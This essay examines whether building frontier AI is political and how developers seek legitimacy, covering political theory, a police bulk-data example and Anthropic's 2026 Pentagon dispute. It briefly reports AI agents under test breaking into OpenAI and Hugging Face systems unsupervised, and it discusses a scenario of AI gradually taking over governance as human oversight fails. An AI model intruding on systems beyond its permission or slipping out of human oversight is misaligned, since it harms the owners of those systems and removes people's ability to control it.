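# Political conflict over advanced AI and how developers try to stay legitimate

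## What do "political" and "legitimate" mean when a company builds advanced AI?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. There are only a few, and they answer first to their owners. Governments buy their models, worry about them and write rules for them, and a single government may do all three at once. The political conflict over advanced AI is largely about who may decide what these companies build, who may use it and on what terms.

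In late 2026, the list of advanced AI developers starts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports what the heads of all three said that September about the pace of the work, and a remark by Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer. Microsoft also trains its own models.

For most purposes, "frontier" AI means the most capable models at a given time, but California has tried to define it in law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text published by the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company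 released that year were trained with fewer operations than the law's threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold one-tenth as high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text but leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

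States have security and economic reasons to care where that is. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that no human directed the individual steps. Intelligence agencies depend on encryption, both their own and other people's, and by early December the National Security Agency and two other US cyber bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) records that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites a CBS News report, based on unnamed sources, that the US military used Claude. The economic stakes are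 also large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a press estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

### Three senses of "political"

People who call building advanced AI political may be making any of three claims, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer gives access to forty banks and software makers and refuses everyone else, including a hospital chain, a foreign telephone company and a police force.

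The decision is political in its effects, whether or not anyone at the developer intended them, because it changes who gets what. The banks can fix their flaws before criminals find them, while the hospitals remain unaware of theirs. But a supermarket that closes a branch also changes who gets what, and few people think a parliament should approve the closure.

It is also an exercise of power over others. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) quotes the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. The developer refuses the model to hospitals that want it and can change the banks' terms at short notice. How much power this gives the developer depends on the alternatives. The refusal is a nuisance if two rivals sell an equally good model, but if none does, the developer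 is deciding how safe a hospital can be. In the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined politics as striving to share power or to influence its distribution, among states or among groups within one. By this definition, a developer acts politically when it keeps its model from the telephone company because it distrusts that company's government.

Some political theorists object to such power even when its holder behaves well. They appeal to the principle of non-domination, which holds that nobody should have an unchecked capacity to interfere in other people's lives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments fail this standard because people affected by a release have no practical way to contest it. It also acknowledges that the developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

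The strongest claim is that the decision needs public authorisation: an elected body, or an agency acting under its laws, should make it, approve it or at least be able to overturn it. Many countries require such authorisation for selling medicines and explosives, but not for selling bread. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates this question from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Even if a model behaved perfectly, people could still ask what right a company had to choose its objectives. Abiri's evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave far more people ways to speak and organise, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about removing posts. In Abiri's view, the board could improve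 how Meta used its power but could not justify Meta having that power. The case is suggestive, but it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the firms' authority and how much was about the results.

Arguing that a company needs authorisation because its work has large effects requires a further premise, about how large or permanent those effects are or whether people can escape them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers the premise that the changes advanced AI brings may be so profound as to require democratic consent. This has the merit of applying to governments as well as companies, since a single national government that takes large decisions for humanity on its own faces a version of the same objection. People who believe AI is political by its nature and people who deny it disagree mainly about whether some such premise is true.

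### Having the right and appearing to have it

Legitimacy has two meanings. Normative legitimacy is actually having the right to exercise a power, whatever people think. Perceived legitimacy is being widely accepted as having that right, which polls, votes and compliance can measure. Writers on AI often conflate the two. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* calls a process legitimate if it "can be and is widely accepted" as fair and also spreads the benefits broadly, which combines a moral standard, a measure of public opinion and a view of how benefits should be distributed. The two meanings should be kept separate because a company can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as when a well-liked company holds a power that nobody should have given it.

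Philosophers disagree about what confers the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the main candidates. For John Locke, nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Locke and Raz were writing about political authority, so their accounts apply only loosely to a company. The hospitals in the example never consented to the developer's list, which would count against the developer on Locke's account. But the developer may know the model's dangers far better than any customer does, which would count in its favour on Raz's. John Rawls adds that legitimacy demands less than justice, so the developer can have the right to draw up a list of customers even if the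 list is unfair.

Weber studied perceived legitimacy and why people obey. He found three grounds: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of rules. Customers may accept a developer's list of permitted buyers because sellers have always chosen their buyers, because they trust the company's founder, or because the terms of service are clear and the company follows them.

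Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Anyone else may use force only so far as the state permits. By this definition, a developer choosing its customers does not rival the state, because it has no police and must go to a public court if a bank breaks its contract. By contrast, the British East India Company, which Singh and Reuel offer as a precedent, kept a private army and collected taxes.

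The police force on the refused list is a harder case, because the state claims the sole right to authorise force and a private supplier is limiting the tools its officers use. The company can reply that declining to sell is not a use of force, but the state can answer that it has no monopoly if a vendor sets the terms. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms raised this question in earnest. Weber's history lends some support to the state's side. In his account, modern states arose when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance away from the private individuals who had owned them. A government that rents its best analytical tools from a company has slightly reversed that process.

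### Beetham's three tests

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the British political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. He rejects Weber's view that legitimacy is only the belief in legitimacy, and calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Weber's view would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations. An observer can check whether power meets Beetham's standard against public evidence. The check has three parts, and each can fail in a different way.

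The first test is legality, which makes power illegitimate if its holder breaks established rules in acquiring or using it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the model's intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on them, by the time of release. The report need not explain why the company turned a particular hospital away. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. If one applied, supplying the telephone company without a licence would fail the test. Otherwise the developer passes fairly easily, partly because the law covers so little. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that SB 53 deals with reporting and gives no public body authority over deployment.

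The rules then need a justification that the powerful and the subordinate share. Beetham looks for a valid source of authority, a holder qualified to exercise it, and a general interest that the arrangement serves. The developer can appeal to its ownership, its expertise and the public's interest in keeping a dangerous tool from criminals. That case is reasonable, but it would fail if the forty customers turned out to be the forty largest spenders. It could also weaken without anyone changing their mind. Beetham argues that the British electoral system lost legitimacy this way, because its results moved away from the fair representation that voters had always believed in. Similarly, people may go on believing that sellers can choose their buyers while the model becomes something no hospital can safely do without. Beetham calls such a gap between rules and beliefs a legitimacy deficit.

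Finally, legitimacy requires actions that express consent. Signing a contract counts, even when the motive is pure self-interest, because it binds the signatory and gives the powerful evidence of consent to show third parties. The developer can therefore point to forty signatures, but the hospitals' patients have signed nothing, and neither have the people whose data the telephone company holds. For Beetham, each society's conventions determine whose consent matters, and a democracy's conventions are stricter about public power than about private trade. Much therefore depends on whether the developer's decision is more like an exercise of public power or a private trade. When people withdraw their consent, for instance by cancelling contracts, the result is what GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists as delegitimation.

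Later writers sometimes describe this account imprecisely. Abiri cites Beetham for the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief among those subject to power, which is close to the definition Beetham set out to refute. The difference affects what counts as evidence. A poll shows how far people accept a developer today, while Beetham's tests can show that this acceptance has a weak basis before poll results change.

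### How organisations win acceptance

Like states, other organisations need acceptance. *Managing Legitimacy*, a 1995 article by the sociologist Mark Suchman, defines legitimacy for organisations in general as a generalised perception that an entity is desirable, proper or appropriate. The article's three kinds of legitimacy are therefore all kinds of perceived legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interest, as when the banks approve of the developer's list because they are on it. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing for society. A hospital that was refused access could in principle grant the developer this, if its managers agreed that wider access would arm criminals. Cognitive legitimacy means being taken for granted, which a developer achieves when nobody thinks to ask why a company is drawing up such a list at all.

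For a developer, these kinds of legitimacy differ in how hard they are to win and how long they last. Discounts and good service can win pragmatic approval, but it is likely to end when the benefits do. Moral approval is harder to manufacture. Cognitive legitimacy is the most comfortable because it puts the organisation beyond dispute. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that AI companies' chief executives seek it in public essays that present the arrival of human-level AI as historically and morally inevitable. The essays are good evidence of what the executives wanted readers to accept, but they don't show whether readers accepted it.

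### Healthy institutions and the parties to the conflict

Many arguments about AI and politics turn on whether trouble arises only because governments work badly. "Healthy institutions" here means elected government, courts, agencies and a press that work roughly as designed and correct their errors, though they may be slow or wrong at first. SB 53 is a small example. The law set a computing threshold that soon missed important models, but it also told a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes. If the legislature acts on good advice, it is healthy in this sense despite the original mistake. This standard assumes a liberal democracy. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the same assumption in its proposals and treats authoritarian systems as a separate inquiry. It also counts some AI systems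 as actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises, but the conflicts of 2025 and 2026 are easier to follow by focusing on the human parties.

Within a state, the official political actors are the executive, the legislature and the courts. The executive buys models, enforces rules and commands the armed forces, so it is often both the developer's customer and its regulator. President Trump's administration encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The legislature can change the law, and a federal country has many legislatures. Courts decide whether the executive, the legislature or the developer has exceeded its powers, but only after somebody sues. Outside the state are rival states, which have their own developers to promote and reasons to fear those of other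 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

Voters live with the results but seldom have a contract with anyone involved, and their formal say comes through elections. Investors have a direct claim on the company and a great deal of money that depends on its speed. The staff are few, but a developer cannot train a model without them. Weber thought that material reward and social honour, and the fear of losing them, ultimately kept a ruler's staff in place. Jacob Coxon gave up both in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed, though he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent.

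## Would building advanced AI be political even if institutions worked well?

If weak government were the only source of conflict over advanced AI, better government would end it. Courts would hear cases in time, agencies would understand the models they inspected, and a developer that obeyed the law could get on with its research. Several writers on technology and democracy give reasons to think that this developer would still be taking part in politics. Put together, their reasons make the following argument:

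1. Building an advanced AI system involves choices that bind other people.
2. Many of those people disagree about the choices, reasonably and in good faith.
3. Healthy institutions settle such disagreements for the time being, but they do not remove them, and they leave some of the choices to the builder.
4. Anyone who makes binding choices for people who reasonably disagree takes part in politics, whatever their motives.
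5. So a developer takes part in politics even where institutions are healthy and its motives are good.

For the argument to work, a choice must "bind" people in the sense that it changes what they can do, or what others can do to them, and they have no practical way to escape it. This is looser than the sense in which a statute binds people, since they have a duty to obey a statute but not a chatbot.

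### Choices built into a technology

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) found choices of this kind in roads, factories and farm machines. His most famous case is about two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to the biographer Robert Caro, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway.

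The mechanical tomato harvester is better evidence because the case doesn't depend on a hidden motive. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s onwards. It saved five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, but production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the dispute concluded that the inventors had not intended to concentrate the industry. Farmworkers still could not escape the harvester's effects, because their employers decided whether to buy it.

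Winner pointed out that choices about a technology remain political after the decision to adopt it. After a utility wins permission for a power line, people can still fight over its route and the design of its towers. Electronic sorters, added to the harvester later, again shifted wealth and power in Californian farming. He thought the earliest choices mattered most, because money, equipment and habit soon fix them in place, and he compared innovations to "legislative acts or political foundings".

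He also considered whether some technologies inherently lead to a particular political order, and distinguished those that require a certain arrangement of power from those that are only strongly compatible with one. The atom bomb is in the first group because democracies and dictatorships alike must keep it under a strict chain of command, at least inside the organisation that handles it. Solar power is in the second group because it is compatible with local, democratic control, but a distant monopoly could still own the panels.

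Advanced AI has so far been more like solar power than the atomic bomb because it hasn't required central control, although it tends to favour it. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that large, centralised companies are best placed to do it. But a ministry, a hospital or a hobbyist can use a model once it is trained. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those available to everyone.

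If a stolen model would be dangerous enough, advanced AI could be political even in a country whose courts and legislature worked well. Winner cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who studied what would happen if power stations ran on plutonium. Ayres expected the risk of theft to create pressure for background checks, wiretaps and a powerful central authority. After a real theft, he thought, the case for searching the whole country to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming. A model that could help anyone make a biological weapon would create a similar case for guards and monitoring.

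For now, the flexibility of AI strengthens the first premise. AI allows many political arrangements, so the decision to adopt it leaves much unsettled, and a great deal depends on who chooses the arrangement.

### Disagreement that survives a vote

The claim that people would still disagree under good government owes most to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a society whose democratic legislature and courts are in reasonably good working order. Most of its members take individual rights seriously, yet they disagree persistently and in good faith about what those rights are. "Good working order" describes how the institutions make decisions, so he expects some of their laws to be unjust and people to disagree about which ones are.

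The disagreements Waldron has in mind include abortion, hate speech and the rights of criminal suspects. A bill of rights bears on all of these without resolving them. Two people can agree that free speech is the key to the question of hate speech and still reach opposite conclusions. In the 1960s, the British Parliament debated and voted on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty. Waldron argues that such a vote gives people a common basis for action but leaves many of the losers as convinced as they were before.

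Jeremy Waldron argued that a society with well-functioning institutions should leave the last word to its legislature, and that judges should not be able to strike down its laws. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that even in "politically and morally healthy societies" courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that might violate fundamental rights. Both scholars assume healthy institutions, yet they disagree about which institution should decide. Neither was writing about companies, but if the authority of judges is open to dispute even when institutions work well, the authority of a developer's managers must be too.

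The fourth premise is weaker than the others. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Estlund takes the guiding idea of Waldron's work to be that politics is about disagreement. But people disagree about many things that nobody would call political. In *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi (2020) argues that the need for a common decision is more fundamental. He adds that even this isn't enough to make a disagreement political, since a cricket team can disagree about its batting order and must settle on one. A disagreement is political when it concerns what a community should do together about its public affairs and people broadly understand it that way.

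On this account, a developer that decides how its model discusses *Hamlet* is not doing politics, even if many readers object, because a country doesn't need an official reading of *Hamlet*. The fourth premise therefore has to be narrowed to say that anyone who makes binding choices on a matter that needs a common public answer takes part in politics. Which matters need one can also change. Winner notes that for decades architects and engineers designed buses and buildings that shut disabled people out, more from neglect than intent. After disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, what had been seen as ordinary engineering became a public question of justice.

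### A police request for bulk data analysis

A single case shows how much the law leaves undecided. Suppose a well-meaning developer in a well-governed country sells a general-purpose model to public bodies. Detectives investigating burglaries at forty homes have the phone-location records of 200,000 people who were in the area on those nights, and they ask the model to find likely suspects. The legislature has debated and passed a law on police data, a judge has approved the collection of these records, and an independent regulator checks that the police comply.

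The developer must now set a default, meaning what the model does unless somebody changes its settings. It may include a usage restriction, which is a limit the developer sets, by contract or training, on what its model may be used for. The developer intends to obey the law in full, and still has these decisions to make:

| Matter | What the law has settled | What the developer must still decide |
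|---|---|---|
| Authority | Police need a judge's approval to collect the records | Whether the model asks for proof of approval or takes the detective's word |
| Scope | Police may use the records to investigate burglary | Whether the model checks named suspects only or searches everyone |
| Errors | Courts may exclude unreliable evidence | How sure the model must be before it gives the police a name |
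| Records | Police must keep a case file | Whether the model logs its own steps, and whether defence lawyers can see them |
| Control | The regulator may inspect the police | Whether the police can change the default themselves |

The decision about errors is political, although it looks technical. Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 people took part in the burglaries. On a loose setting, the model flags 90 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The police receive the names of 18 burglars and about 2,000 innocent people, so fewer than one name in a hundred is right. On a strict setting, the model flags 60 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The police then receive the names of 12 burglars and about 200 innocent people, so roughly one name in eighteen is right. The strict setting spares about 1,800 innocent people a visit from the police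 but misses six more burglars. A family whose home was burgled may reasonably prefer the loose setting, while someone whom the police once wrongly questioned may reasonably prefer the strict one. They disagree about the rights of suspects, and engineers cannot settle that disagreement by improving the code.

The developer has no neutral option. If it lets the model do whatever a detective asks, it accepts the police's view of how far they should go, and if it has the model refuse, it puts its own view in place of theirs. Refusal is hard to defend if the legislature has specifically approved this kind of search. Waldron objects to a handful of unelected judges overriding the people's representatives, and the company's managers are also unelected. Still, a refusal leaves the law in force, and the detectives can turn to their own analysts or to another supplier if a good one exists.

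The developer can shrink its own role by publishing the default, asking the regulator to choose the error rate, or leaving the settings to an elected police authority. The legislature can also write an error rate into law at its next session. But the model has to behave in some way until these bodies decide, and its next version may be able to match the phone records to faces on street cameras, which nobody had considered when the law passed. Even healthy institutions, which can take back any particular choice from the developer, can't make every choice in advance.

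### Whether to build it at all

The police example assumes that the model already exists. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal ask the earlier question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person.

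Their first answer is that a few people at a few companies are making a choice that will profoundly affect everyone, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". A company's board cannot represent all those people, even if its members are public-spirited. AGI is also not inevitable. Governments have shown with human cloning that they can stop a technology, although cloning never attracted investment on this scale.

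The research is not "self-evidently" illegitimate, because a legislature that could ban it and does not has, in a sense, allowed it, as legislatures allow most inventions. But a legislature may fail to ban something because it approves or because it never considered the matter. A healthy democracy would presumably debate a change as large as the one Lazar and Pascal expect. Their argument works better as a demand for that debate than as proof that the research is already illegitimate.

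They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. They credit some developers with real improvements from consulting the public about how models should behave, but the developer still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. When tens of billions of dollars of investment are at stake, they expect developers to put investors' interests ahead of the public's wherever the two conflict, for instance over which data to train on.

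Lazar and Pascal's last worry would remain even if the public voted for AGI and the developers made it safe. A system that outperformed people at most mental work would probably outperform them at governing. Citizens might first let it enforce rules, then write them, and eventually choose society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal don't expect human supervisors to prevent this, because decades of research show that people oversee automated systems poorly. Voters could be less willing to hand over power than this forecast assumes. Still, having healthy institutions when a technology arrives may not be enough, because they can decline if it works so well that people let it govern.

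Some contributors to online forums on AI risk go further and call deploying AGI an act of aggression even if the system is aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what its makers intend. They argue that such a powerful system would impose its makers' values on billions of people who had no say. Many would object to the results. Some people believe that work or mortality gives life its meaning, and some religions and states might see the new order as the end of their own. On this view, good results would not excuse the makers, just as they would not excuse a surgeon who operated on a stranger without consent.

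The argument correctly separates alignment from consent, but the word "aggression" depends on a scenario in which one system becomes so powerful so quickly that its makers can impose their wishes on everyone. Critics on the same forums answer that if several companies have comparable systems, customers will choose the ones that serve their own purposes. They add that the same reasoning would make industrialisation an act of aggression. Calling something aggression also suggests that its victims may use force to stop it, and people do not usually gain that right when a neighbour changes their lives without asking. The word is an exaggeration for an ordinary model release in a competitive market, but it would fit a developer that could overpower every government, and governments may react to the prospect alone.

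### Objections

A wider difficulty is that railways, electricity and the motor car also changed the lives of people who never agreed to them, so calling AI political may add nothing. Winner would accept the comparison, since he wanted people to give highways and television networks the same careful attention they give to the rules of politics. But this defence supports calling AI political only in the sense that those technologies are political too.

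The police example gives a better answer to the objection. A spreadsheet adds up whatever figures a detective enters, and its maker never has to decide whether it should. A language model's developer trains it to respond to plain-language requests, so the developer must decide which ones it will meet, in policing, medicine and teaching at once. Few earlier manufacturers had that kind of control over how customers used a product after the sale. The objection therefore defeats an argument based only on AI's large effects, but it is much weaker against the claim that developers exercise power.

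Defenders of the market say that customers consent. If people dislike a model's defaults, they can buy another, and liberal societies value the freedom to build and sell things within the law. A market can even accommodate disagreement better than a vote, because it lets a church school and a nightclub choose different models instead of imposing one choice on both. This argument is strong when the buyer is also the person affected, but it doesn't apply to the 200,000 people in the phone records. The police chose the model, and the people it wrongly flags can't switch to another.

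A related defence is that a company has done its duty once it obeys good law. A healthy legislature leaves whatever it doesn't regulate to private judgement, so a developer that uses its own judgement is acting as the system is meant to work. This may well be right about duty, and it shows that the developer has broken no rule and perhaps deserves no blame. But people who vote, lobby or stand for office also act within the law, and they are taking part in politics. The defence rebuts a charge of wrongdoing, which is not part of the five-step argument.

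The objection with the most research behind it is that AI is a normal technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents this as a description of AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Before a new ability can change the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would leave time for ordinary policy.

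In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan limit this argument. Slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal can use a model without first reorganising a company. Against misuse they recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, for example by finding security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

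They concede that the United States is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience depends on. That obstacle would be much smaller in a country with healthy institutions, so their case is strongest under the conditions that the five-step argument assumes.

Others doubt the premise. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best things he has read about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong and AI starts to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual change can still differ in kind from past ones. That is a fair point, but it does not show that AI is such a change.

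Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, normal technologies have been political too. Their example is encryption. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Ordinary policy worked, but it took years of political conflict. The normal-technology view is therefore mainly an argument about how urgent the politics is and which tools governments should use. It is less reassuring in the police case, where detectives could put their request to the model on the day they received it.

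### Talk of superintelligence as a political move

Other critics think this argument is wrong about where the politics lies. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, already benefit the companies making those predictions. By warning of a catastrophe while racing to build the systems that might cause it, executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build them. The public then debates hypothetical machines instead of the software that sets the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses or directs police to particular neighbourhoods.

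O'Sullivan cites the November 2023 attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, as evidence of what really drives the companies. Microsoft had no formal control over the board but had invested $13 billion, and it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode is good evidence that money can override a company's stated mission. It is little evidence about whether the executives' warnings are true, since people can profit from a correct warning. It is also harder to treat every such warning as a distraction after AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026.

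The criticism still supports the conclusion that developers are political actors, and it adds another reason. A company that persuades the public that AGI is inevitable has influenced a collective decision before anyone votes. O'Sullivan disagrees with Lazar and Pascal about how seriously to take AGI, but all three insist that the public should decide whether to pursue it. O'Sullivan adds that citizens can judge whether predictive policing should exist without understanding how a model learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. Nor do they need that knowledge to choose between wrongly flagging 2,000 people and 200.

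### The sense in which building AI is political

People call AI development political in three senses: it changes who gets what, it exercises power over others, and it needs public authorisation. The argument easily establishes the first, but tomato harvesters are political in that sense too. It establishes the second only for choices that concern a matter needing a common public answer and affect people who cannot go elsewhere. The police default is one of those choices, even with good motives and good laws.

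It does not establish the third, which needs a premise about the scale or permanence of the effects. Lazar and Pascal supply one for AGI, but its strength depends on whether AGI turns out to be what they describe. For choices like the police default, a weaker requirement is easier to defend: an elected body should be able to find out what the developer chose and overturn it, as it already can where institutions are healthy.

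## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The dispute resembled the police example, except that this customer could punish its supplier. The government declared the company a security risk, and two federal courts then disagreed about whether officials had acted lawfully.

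### From supplier to security risk

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

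Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. But they had never been allowed to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits were only contractual. Once Claude was running on a military system, Anthropic could not enforce them or see what anyone asked the model to do.

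In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Over the winter, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would breach a rule covering all suppliers.

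The two sides also came to distrust each other's motives. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. They may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael thought they were claiming the right to approve military operations. Then an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, questioned Claude's part in an overseas operation. Based on press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability or about the raid's legality or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

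Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning that its product was a security risk and would be barred from covered federal work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the military would be unlikely to force a company to supply a product it considered too dangerous to use.

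Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a company that supplied the army from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

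OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the technical "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His criticism deserves somewhat less weight because he was a competitor who had just lost the business. Still, he had a point about the original terms, because a promise to follow existing law doesn't prevent any AI surveillance that the law doesn't cover.

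The Pentagon completed its paperwork after the announcement. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons, and on March 3, Hegseth made formal determinations under two laws. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to March 6.

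### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two places on March 9 because the two laws have different routes to court. Congress sent challenges under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, an older law on military purchasing, in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Both laws require the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define the risk differently:

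| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered IT product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
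| Ruling | August 27: Anthropic won | September 25: the Pentagon won, 2–1 |

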